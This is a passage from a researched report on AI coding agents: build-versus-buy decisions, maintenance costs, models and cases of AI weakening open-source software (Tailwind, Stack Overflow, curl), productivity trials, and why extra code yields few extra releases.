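| The firm's own skills | Staff must be able to direct agents and check their work | Favours buying if the firm lacks such staff |

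Klotz treats the last factor as a threshold, so a firm without the skills shouldn't build, however good the other factors look. He also points out that if every firm can cheaply build custom programs, having one no longer gives a competitive advantage. The lasting advantage may be a firm's experience in directing agents and checking their work.

His advice on what to build and what to buy depends on which of four types an application belongs to. Firms should by default build commodity utilities, which are simple, generic tools such as internal reports. They should consider building first for distinctive custom applications, such as a firm's own pricing analysis. They should usually buy regulated standard applications, such as healthcare records, and critical systems of record, such as a bank's core accounts, but may build extensions around the critical systems.

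The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes a good example of a commodity utility. The tool was easy to replace, but replacing it saved only $120 a year. Two hours of upkeep a year at $60 an hour would cancel that saving. Some tools may need less upkeep. Desai of Warp, a developer-tools company, told LeadDev that Warp's own documentation product took about two days to build and that simple applications like it need very little maintenance.

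Distinctive custom applications probably need more upkeep, because they follow the firm's way of working and have to change with it. The case for building them depends more on their value to the firm than on low costs. Klotz has not tested his recommendations on firms' actual decisions, and he says weighting the factors differently could change the advice for borderline applications.

### If agents do the upkeep

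Besides writing features, agents can fix bugs and update dependencies. In the model, *u* is the team's time, so halving the time each repair takes has the same effect as halving the number of repairs. Shore accepts this in a postscript. The remaining disagreement is about whether agents speed up upkeep as much as they speed up writing code.

Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, thinks they can if people use them well. In *Just aim the cannon correctly*, he agrees with Shore about the danger but says he has spent most of his AI-assisted time in 2026 on making routine work easier, for example by removing dependencies and having agents investigate problems in the background. He sees the worst results where teams use agents only to add features. When a feature takes an afternoon instead of a week, people think less carefully about whether they need it.

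Duke reports large benefits but gives no measurements. Treude describes an informal experiment in which Edwards-Alexander had an agent-written file of about 17,000 lines tidied up. Afterward, an agent had to read 83% less text to make the same change. This suggests that spending on tidying can pay off, at least for a file in poor shape. But people were still doing most of the upkeep in 2025. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that they made about 83% of the later changes to the agent-written files it examined.

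Settling the question would require following comparable teams with and without agents for several years and recording what each spends on upkeep, in staff time and AI charges, per feature in use. Measuring upkeep per line would be misleading, because an agent that writes ten times as many lines for the same feature could make each line look cheap to maintain. The study would also have to count unfixed bugs and outdated dependencies, since a team can cut its upkeep spending for a while by neglecting the work. If upkeep per feature falls as fast as writing speeds up, agents meet Shore's condition in full. If it stays the same, teams still end up with more software than they would have had, but they spend more of their time maintaining it. They could eventually end up with less software only if upkeep per feature rises.

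## The view that AI weakens open-source software

A firm that builds its own expenses program with an agent will rarely own all the code in it, because agents usually take some from open-source packages, which become the program's dependencies. Commercial products also rely on open-source packages. The Financial Times app uses more than 2,000, according to Learner (2026) in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*.

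Some economists and maintainers fear that AI coding agents will weaken open-source software by leaving maintainers with more work and less reward. Agents use packages without bringing maintainers the attention, contacts and sales that human users bring. They also make it easy for people to send maintainers poor code and false bug reports.

### How maintainers are repaid

Maintainers give their software away, but many gain from having users. A popular package builds its maintainer's reputation, which can lead to a job or a consulting contract. A few months before a job interview at the Financial Times, Learner released a free program that traces where rivers flow, and credits it with winning the job. Other maintainers sell support, paid add-ons or a version they run for the customer. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that he estimates has 30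 billion installations. He has worked on it full time since 2019, largely because some companies pay for support.

Much of what maintainers gain from open-source work depends on people dealing with the project directly. A programmer who reads a package's documentation may notice the paid version. Someone who reports a fault shows the maintainer what needs fixing, and may later contribute a repair. If an agent chooses the package, installs it and works around its faults, the programmer may never learn its name, and the maintainer gets nothing from the additional user.

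AI may also make open-source work less useful as proof of skill. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied open-source projects run by US public companies after the launch of GitHub Copilot. Junior developers moved towards more creative work, which fits the idea that ordinary coding had become a weaker signal of ability. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, told Learner that many people who submit low-effort AI code simply want to put "Python contributor" on their CV. As more of them succeed, that credential becomes weaker evidence of skill for all other contributors.

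### A model of the shared supply

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version of the argument, an economic model. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI system, often without reading the code.

In the model, each user picks one package from those on offer. Better packages attract more users, but people have different needs, so no package attracts everyone. Users benefit from higher quality and from a wider choice, which makes it more likely that one of the packages meets their needs.

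Developers pay to build a project before they know how good it will be. Once they know, they decide whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and ongoing maintenance, and it brings the developer a reward for each user. Only projects above a certain quality attract enough users to cover that cost, so developers keep the others private.

Developers keep starting projects until the expected reward only just covers the cost of building one, which economists call free entry. They also build with existing packages, so a larger and better supply makes new projects cheaper and attracts more developers. The same feedback speeds up a decline. Together, these assumptions give a simple formula for the number of shared packages:

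*Shared packages = reward per user / (cost of sharing × a constant)*

Cheaper coding leads to more projects, but they compete for the same users, which raises the quality a project needs to be worth sharing. In the model these two effects cancel out exactly, so the cost of writing code does not appear in the result.

Koren and colleagues then let a share *v* of all use go through AI. Four other parameters determine the results. Existing software contributes a share β = 1/3 to producing new software. The spread of project quality is γ = 3, and a lower value would put a few projects even further ahead of the rest. The ease of switching is σ = 1.5 between packages and θ = 3 between direct use and AI use.

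In the short run, developers build with AI but users still deal with projects directly, so the reward per user stays the same. In the long run, users also go through AI, and the reward falls to 1 − *v* of its old level. Compared with a world without AI:

*Short-run entry = (1 − v)^(−β/(θη)) = (1 − v)^(−0.125)*

*Long-run entry = (1 − v)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η) = (1 − v)^1.125*

*Long-run user welfare = (1 − v)^((1/σ − 1/θ)(1 + β/(γη))) = (1 − v)^0.375*

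Here η is 1 − β/γ, and entry is the number of projects developers start. The table gives the results for several values of *v*.

| Level compared with no AI | Short run, *v* = 0.7 | Long run, *v* = 0.5 | Long run, *v* = 0.7 | Long run, *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward per user | 100% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Entry | 116% | 46% | 26% | 7% |
| Shared packages | 100% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Average quality of shared packages | 105% | 97% | 95% | 91% |
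| User welfare | 105% | 77% | 64% | 42% |

If 70% of use passes through AI, users' welfare first rises by about 5% but later falls to about 36% below its original level. Most of the loss comes from having fewer packages to choose from. AI makes each package about 1.5 times as useful, and average quality falls by only 5%. But 70% of the packages disappear, so many users no longer find one that suits them, and this alone would cut their welfare to 45% of its original level.

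In this example, AI cuts the cost of building a new project by only about 12%, because existing software accounts for just a third of what goes into it. According to Koren and colleagues, the reward per user could therefore fall by only about 11% without reducing entry, but in their long-run scenario it falls by 70%.

### What the result depends on

Users can be better off than before AI even when fewer projects enter, if AI makes each package more useful. In the same equations, with *v* = 0.7, users are worse off only if the reward falls by more than about 45%.

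Whether it falls that far depends on how much of maintainers' reward comes from direct use. They are also rewarded through sources such as grants, company licences and wages from employers who let staff work on a project. Koren and colleagues calculate that if people who use a package through AI bring its maintainer nothing, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from these other sources to keep entry unchanged. About 35% would be enough to keep users as well off as before AI.

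Nobody has measured this share for open source as a whole. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as employees' working time. This suggests that the share is large for the packages companies care about most. Small projects, which often have no company behind them, depend more on being noticed. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* quotes the worry that if the maintainers of small projects give up, nobody will produce "the next Linux".

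The model also keeps the cost of sharing fixed, although agents might reduce the part that comes from documentation and maintenance. If agents cut the total cost of sharing by 70%, the number of shared packages would return to its old level even with *v* = 0.7. The packages would be about a third worse on average, but users would be exactly as well off as before AI, because AI would make each package more useful. If poor contributions and false reports instead doubled the cost of sharing, only 15% of the packages would remain.

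Some of the model's numbers are rough as well. No estimate of σ exists for open-source packages, so Koren and colleagues borrowed one from a study of video games. They estimated θ from trials of early coding assistants. The model also assumes that packages differ only in quality, but some are visible to many people while others run deep inside larger programs. These hidden packages never had many visitors, so their maintainers have less to lose when visitors stop coming.

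### Tailwind and Stack Overflow

The clearest example of falling rewards is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, sells products that people discover through the free documentation. Koren and colleagues report that weekly downloads have kept rising, but visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue has fallen by close to 80%. In January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. The founder, Adam Wathan, blames AI.

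Wathan's explanation fits the model well, but it may be incomplete. Revenue fell by much more than visits did, so the remaining visitors must also have been buying less. Some people who would once have bought ready-made designs may now ask an AI system for them. If so, AI was competing with the paid product as well as reducing visits. A maintainer who sells support for a complicated server program might lose much less.

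Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, has declined even more. It received about 113,000 new questions a month in 2022. Malo and colleagues count 986 in September 2026, a fall of more than 99%. The decline began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then, monthly questions had already fallen by almost half from their peak of 207,000 in March 2014.

AI did speed up Stack Overflow's decline. Koren and colleagues cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared the site with similar forums whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. They found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. This shows how quickly programmers will stop asking people for help when a machine can answer, but not how much open-source maintainers lost. Some maintainers may be glad to stop answering the same beginners' questions every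 week.

Learner reports a more direct test by Koren's group. In experiments with six coding models, the group found that packages the models often recommended had large increases in downloads but no matching increase in the engagement that sustains maintainers.

### Fewer packages in use

In the model, the choice of packages narrows because developers stop sharing them. AI could also narrow the choice by recommending the same few packages to everyone. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) finds some evidence of this. When access to GitHub Copilot widened in October 2021, Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language popular for statistics. Batikas compared 1,351 packages that exist for both languages.

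Downloads of the Python versions rose by about 10% relative to the R versions. Developers also copied the Python projects more often to work on them. However, only the quarter of packages that other software already relied on most gained more new dependents. Models like the one behind Copilot suggested these packages 2.3 times as often as others. The resulting loss of variety was equivalent to removing about 28 of the 961 packages.

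A loss of 3% is small compared with the model's 70%, and the rise in copies suggests people were still engaging with projects. Both results come from the years when AI coding tools mainly offered autocomplete, so they resemble the model's short run and are weak evidence about its long run. Batikas expects agents to have a larger effect because they add dependencies themselves.

### False reports at curl

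The best evidence on the work AI creates for maintainers comes from curl. In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). But about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Most of the rest were invalid but not obviously AI-generated, although the team suspected AI in many cases.

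A false report can take hours to dismiss, because a convincing description of a nonexistent flaw takes longer to check than an obviously silly one. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He used a form asking people to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

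According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), false reports stopped being a problem in March, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15–16%, about its level before AI. Ending the payments may have helped, but better models probably mattered more, since maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

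The work didn't decrease when the false reports stopped. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all day on them. Most now took effort to assess because they described actual problems. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (June 2026), he apologised for leaving other people's proposed improvements unreviewed. In October the project began asking people to report less serious security problems in public, so that more volunteers could help with them.

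In the model's terms, AI raised curl's cost of sharing twice, first through false reports and then through accurate ones. The accurate reports at least make the software safer for users. Curl may attract more reports than most projects because it is unusually famous, but it may also handle them better because it already had a full-time developer.

### Low-quality contributions

Proposed code changes cause a similar problem. Saffron (2025), in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, points out that AI can write hundreds of lines in minutes but has not made them quick to review. Even a change that works may not be worth the time it takes to check. Van Rossum adds that AI tends to alter parts of a file unrelated to the problem, which makes reviews more tedious. He also remembers people running a spellchecker over Python's documentation and submitting the result, so worthless contributions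 are not new, but AI has made them much easier to produce.

Maintainers used to review beginners' code partly because a beginner might, after several corrected attempts, understand the project well enough to become a maintainer. A person who passes the review comments to an AI agent may learn very little. Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, stopped accepting outside contributions in January 2026. He asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. A maintainer who knows the project can give an agent better instructions than a stranger can.

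A shortage of successors could do more lasting harm than the wasted hours. Learner describes it as a danger for projects that already depend on one or two people. Closing a project to outsiders also keeps out the few who would have stayed.

Other projects have adopted less drastic rules:

- Some ban AI-generated code altogether. A forum thread, *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, names the operating systems NetBSD and postmarketOS and the games library SDL.
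- Some punish careless use. A maintainer writing in the Plone community's discussion of the Koren paper, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, suspends offenders for 24 hours so that they can read the project's guidelines.
- Curl allows AI-assisted code, but its maintainers review every change and take responsibility for it.

GitHub has also introduced policies and features to counter low-quality AI code, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026).

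A ban on AI-assisted code is hard to enforce, since good AI-assisted code may look like any other code. Curl's experience with its declaration form suggests that honest contributors will obey such rules and careless ones will ignore them. Limiting how much newcomers can submit may work better, because nobody has to guess how the code was written.

### Projects that use AI themselves

Maintainers' complaints describe the worst cases, while wider samples of projects give a more typical picture. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Song and colleagues of open-source projects whose developers used GitHub Copilot. The projects produced more and attracted more participants, but took longer to integrate contributions. With more contributors, more people have to agree on how the contributions fit together. The finding supports the idea that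 coordination becomes a bottleneck as writing code gets faster, but it does not suggest that projects are collapsing.

Fang and colleagues collected developers' conversations with AI tools from public projects. Their main analysis compares 608 projects before and after developers started using AI. Afterward, the projects tended to have more active contributors and to depend less on a few of them. Fang and colleagues found no broad decline in code quality or in the share of proposed changes that maintainers accepted.

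These results are encouraging, but they come from projects that chose to use AI and to publish their conversations with it. Many of the projects were also young, and young projects often gain contributors anyway, so Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 114 larger and more mature projects. Even so, their sample provides little evidence about established projects that receive unwanted AI code from strangers. In a survey of 25 of the developers, respondents considered other people's AI-generated code harder to maintain than their own.

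### Can AI repay maintainers in saved work?

AI could make up for maintainers' lower rewards by doing some of their work. At curl, AI tools comment on proposed changes and often find problems after human reviewers have no more objections. Stenberg says the project would merge worse code without the tools. He still considers human reviews much better overall, so the tools have not replaced curl's reviewers.

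It is unclear how far such help has spread among the most important packages. In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used packages, the share of commits that openly credited AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Only 687 of the 3,533 repositories active in that year had any such commits, and ten repositories accounted for about 41% of these commits. The real share must be higher because some AI use goes uncredited, but there is little sign yet that AI does most of the work of maintaining these packages.

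Developers are also publishing many more new packages. This is consistent with Koren and colleagues' model, which also predicts a burst of new projects in the short run, most of which attract few users. A better test would be whether established packages keep receiving releases and whether new maintainers replace those who leave.

Another reply is that open source will matter less if agents can write whatever a program needs. Two groups have already used AI to rewrite curl in the programming language Rust, and one says it spent $8,600. Stenberg points out on his blog, under *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that the agents in both cases had curl's code, documentation and thousands of tests to work from. During the roughly three weeks that one rewrite took, curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the rewrite has none of those fixes.

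A private copy of a component as complicated as curl therefore saves a firm nothing unless the firm also keeps up with the repairs. But having an agent write a twenty-line function may take less work than keeping track of another dependency. Open source could then lose many of its smallest packages without much harm, although in the model this would count as a loss of variety. Stenberg does not believe that AI will kill open source, because developers need common building blocks to work quickly, but he expects its funding problems to continue.

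### Paying for open source

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians. Coding agents already record which packages they install, and AI companies measure their customers' usage in detail. A company could set aside part of its subscription income and divide it among the maintainers of the packages its agents used.

If maintainers had no other income, the payments for each AI user would have to equal 84% of what maintainers earn from a direct user to keep entry unchanged, or about 35% to keep users as well off.

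Koren and colleagues say that the scheme needs coordination more than new technology, but coordination may be the hardest part. An AI company that pays maintainers has higher costs than rivals that do not, but gets no better packages, since everyone can use them. The companies would also have to decide how to count use. If they paid for each installation, someone could set up a program to install the same package repeatedly. Batikas's results suggest that most of the money could go to packages that are already popular, because agents choose those most often. Money also cannot replace every reward. Koren told Learner that developers want to be popular among humans and may see little point in writing something that only machines use.

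Grants and sponsorship don't depend on counting use. Governments, foundations and companies can choose packages that are important but rarely noticed, and the funding continues when users switch to AI. GitHub lets people sponsor maintainers directly, and npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, lets maintainers publish a donation link. But here too, each company has a reason to let others pay.

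Maintainers can also sell something that people using AI agents still need, such as support. Stenberg would like more of the companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts, though he doubts many will. The money would let the project pay more developers to share the work. He writes that he sometimes envies projects whose serious bugs made headlines, because some of them then received enough money to hire several engineers. Tailwind's help also came late. The web-hosting company Vercel announced on 8 January 2026, two days after the layoffs, that it would sponsor the project, according to FAUN.dev's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of its engineering team*.

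## How much of the extra code becomes software people use

All three views assume that coding agents let people produce more software. Agents clearly let people produce more code, but before a change reaches users, someone has to review it, fit it into the program and publish a release. People then have to find the program and want it. So far, much of the extra code doesn't seem to become software people use. By the most detailed estimate, AI tools have nearly tripled the number of changes developers record but raised the number of releases by only about 30%. New apps as a group get no more use than before.

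### Trials that assign AI at random

Comparing developers who choose to use AI with those who don't can mislead, because the keenest or busiest developers may adopt it first. A randomised trial avoids this by choosing at random which developers get AI, or which tasks they may use it for.

The best-known early trials tested autocomplete. Cui and colleagues randomly gave some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company access to GitHub Copilot. Those with access completed 26% more tasks on average. Juniors made most of this gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to the program) rose 12.9–21.8%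 at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

Counts like these can rise without more work getting done, because developers may split the same work into smaller pieces. In a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) therefore timed tasks that developers had defined in advance. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and features, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude models from early 2025.

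Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which developers estimate their own gains.

Much of the slowdown probably came from the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well. The AI tools lacked information about the projects' unwritten conventions, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and think AI could speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

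METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect.

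These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut eight of them to 9.5 hours each and the other two to four hours each, saving 16% overall. If the developer holds back those two, the measured saving is only 5%.

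A blogger's reanalysis of the data gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

METR had also cut the experiment's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged developers from taking part. Developers who did something else while an agent ran found it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

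A later trial looked at finished work, but the participants were social scientists. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes giving 400 researchers access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not produce more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. No comparable trial seems to exist for professional developers using mid-2026 agents.

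### From lines of code to releases

The most detailed evidence comes from developers' records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted autocomplete in 2022 or agents in 2025. They identified adopters from Microsoft's data on Copilot and from traces that agents leave in public projects, such as instruction files for Claude Code.

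They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool, and used that developer's record from exactly a year earlier. They chose the earlier record because developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. They also required the matched developer to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding day, since people often try a new tool when they are already busy.

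To see whether busy periods still distorted the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but a 23% increase in commits for Docker, a tool for packaging programs. Even if busy periods caused the whole Docker increase, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% increase they found for agents working beside a developer. Adopters and their matches had also followed similar trends before adoption.

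The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents beside a developer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

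Agents working beside a developer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by 20%. Wordier code may account for some of the extra lines, but it wouldn't explain why the gains keep shrinking between commits and releases.

The last column adds up the separate effects of the three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues did not follow any one group of developers through all three, so the totals of 180%, 50% and 30% are rougher than the figures for each tool.

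The results for releases are the least certain. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who adopted agents, so they exclude anyone whose first release came later. They also count each release once, however much it contains, so a project that publishes every month could be adding twice as many features without raising the count. The effect also varied by tool. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, but there was no clear increase for OpenAI's Codex or for Copilot's agent inside the editor.

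### Which developers gain

Working alongside AI agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Averaging such percentages overstates the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another goes from 20 to 32, the average gain is 130%, but their combined total rises only 67%.

Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found gains from AI only among experienced developers. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to commits by about 160,000 developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. They estimate that using AI this much raises a developer's commits by 3.6% on average, and by 6.2% for experienced developers. Early-career developers showed no significant gain,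 even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

The 3.6% is probably an underestimate, because the classifier's mistakes hide part of the effect. The data also end before coding agents arrived.

These results conflict with the company trials, in which juniors gained most. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code. Yet METR's developers were very experienced and still slowed down, especially on the tasks they knew best. AI may help most when a developer can judge code well but doesn't already know the program, which would fit most of these results. Consistent with this, developers who used more AI also tried more new combinations of ready-made components.

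### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through stages. Lines of code become files, then commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. Suppose AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* while this further work stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of:

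*(w × A^ρ + 1 − w)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here *w* is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A high σ means that plenty of code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. A σ near zero means that production needs code and reviewers in nearly fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are σ = 0.25 and *w* = 0.75.

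For example, if the weights are equal (*w* = 0.5) and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3, doubling only the code raises output by 21%, because (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes and output rises by only 26%, because 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26. Doubling both the code and the human work would double output.

With the fitted weight of 0.75, more of the gain passes through each stage, but there are five stages between lines of code and releases. The table applies the formula once for a single stage and five times for the whole chain.

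| Amount of code | Output after one stage, equal weights | Output after one stage, fitted weight | Releases, fitted weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twice as much | +21% | +43% | +8% |
| Ten times as much | +26% | +59% | +9% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +59% | +9% |

In the fitted model, a tool that only writes code can raise releases by at most about 9%. Agents working alongside a developer raised them by 20%, which suggests that the agents also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from pull requests, which rose by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

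The model is rough because Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five data points and assumed that every stage works alike. They also held the human work at each stage fixed, although developers who write less code by hand can spend more time reviewing and releasing it. If the developer in the equal-weights example initially spends half the day writing code, then hands all the writing to agents and spends the whole day on the later stages, the human input to those stages doubles and output rises by 152% instead of 26%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer similarly suggests smaller teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

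Better AI models may also ease the bottleneck. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the increase in commits levelled off under two successive models, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The developer records end in March 2026, so they don't cover models released since. The economic model implies that newer agents will raise releases much more if people can trust their code with less review than if the agents only write it faster.

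### Inside companies

The GitHub figures cover only public projects, and companies develop much of their software in private. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking engineering work. They compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These increases are smaller than those on GitHub partly because not everyone at an adopting firm uses the tools.

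Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished work. They counted completed tasks, whose code was already in use, and completed projects or features. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12% from agents. The tasks didn't seem to get bigger either.

Chen and Stratton also observed the bottleneck directly. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This supports the bottleneck explanation better than the GitHub data alone, which show the gains shrinking but not why. The company Faros AI found a similar pattern among 22,000 developers by May 2026, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Individual gains persisted, but review times and bugs grew several times faster.

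Some companies report how much of their code AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the share at 75% of new code in 2026. The share doesn't measure how much useful software a company produces, so a company could reach 75% without releasing anything extra.

### New apps and packages

Releases matter little if nobody uses them, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked four software marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps declined for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though the increase began before agents arrived. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

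Total use did not rise in any of the four. For Apple, Google and Chrome, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

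The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for new apps. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and some apps may need more than three months to attract users.

More people may be finding a niche app that suits them, even if they use no more new apps overall. Demirer and colleagues also argue that the growing share of unnoticed apps rules out this benefit from better choice, but that seems too strong. If the share of Apple apps that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that do still grows as long as total releases rise by more than half, and releases have roughly doubled.

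The supply of open-source packages has grown faster too. Malo and colleagues find that the number of new packages on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, grew by 1% a year between December 2022 and January 2025 and by 23% a year after that. Growth before ChatGPT had been 26% a year, so PyPI has only returned to roughly its old pace. On crates.io, the equivalent for Rust, growth jumped from 19% to 123% a year. Growth also sped up in the main collections for Ruby and PHP.

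Developers also uploaded code to GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Previously, the average increase was 15% a year. The number of new public projects on GitHub rose by 67% over twelve months.

The timing fits the arrival of agents, but spam, changes in the collections' rules and an influx of new developers may also have contributed. Some of the new packages are more than throwaway experiments. Growth on PyPI also sped up among packages that published a second release within 90 days, although a second release is weak evidence of lasting use.

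All these public counts miss software that people build only for their own use. A firm's in-house expenses program might have thirty users and replace a subscription without appearing in an app store or a public project. Chen and Stratton's data would miss it too unless the firm tracked its engineering work with Jellyfish. Flat app downloads are therefore weak evidence against the view that customers will build software they now buy.

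## Whether coding agents make maintenance cheaper or harder

Extra code is only a burden if it costs a lot to maintain. The best experiments so far suggest that AI-written code that works is about as easy to change as code that people wrote. Unnoticed mistakes are a bigger problem, because agents keep building on them. The newest models make fewer mistakes, but agents working alone rarely find their own, so someone still has to check their work.

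### When people change AI-written code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 39 developers added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and 37 without one. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other developers, who extended it without AI.

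The median time to extend code was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for the rest. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for code written with AI, so the data are compatible with no effect. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

The trial makes a very large penalty unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one, such as 38 extra minutes, or 22% more work. Only a third of the developers assigned to extend the code finished, and each made a single extension. The trial took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent. A developer who accepts suggestions a few lines at a time probably reads most of the code, but one who delegates a whole feature may not. The lead author works at CodeScene, a company that makes tools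 for measuring code quality.

### Warnings and complexity in real projects

Studies of public projects cover far more code but rarely measure maintenance costs directly. Researchers instead count things that should predict those costs, such as warnings from static analysis tools, which look for likely problems without running the program.

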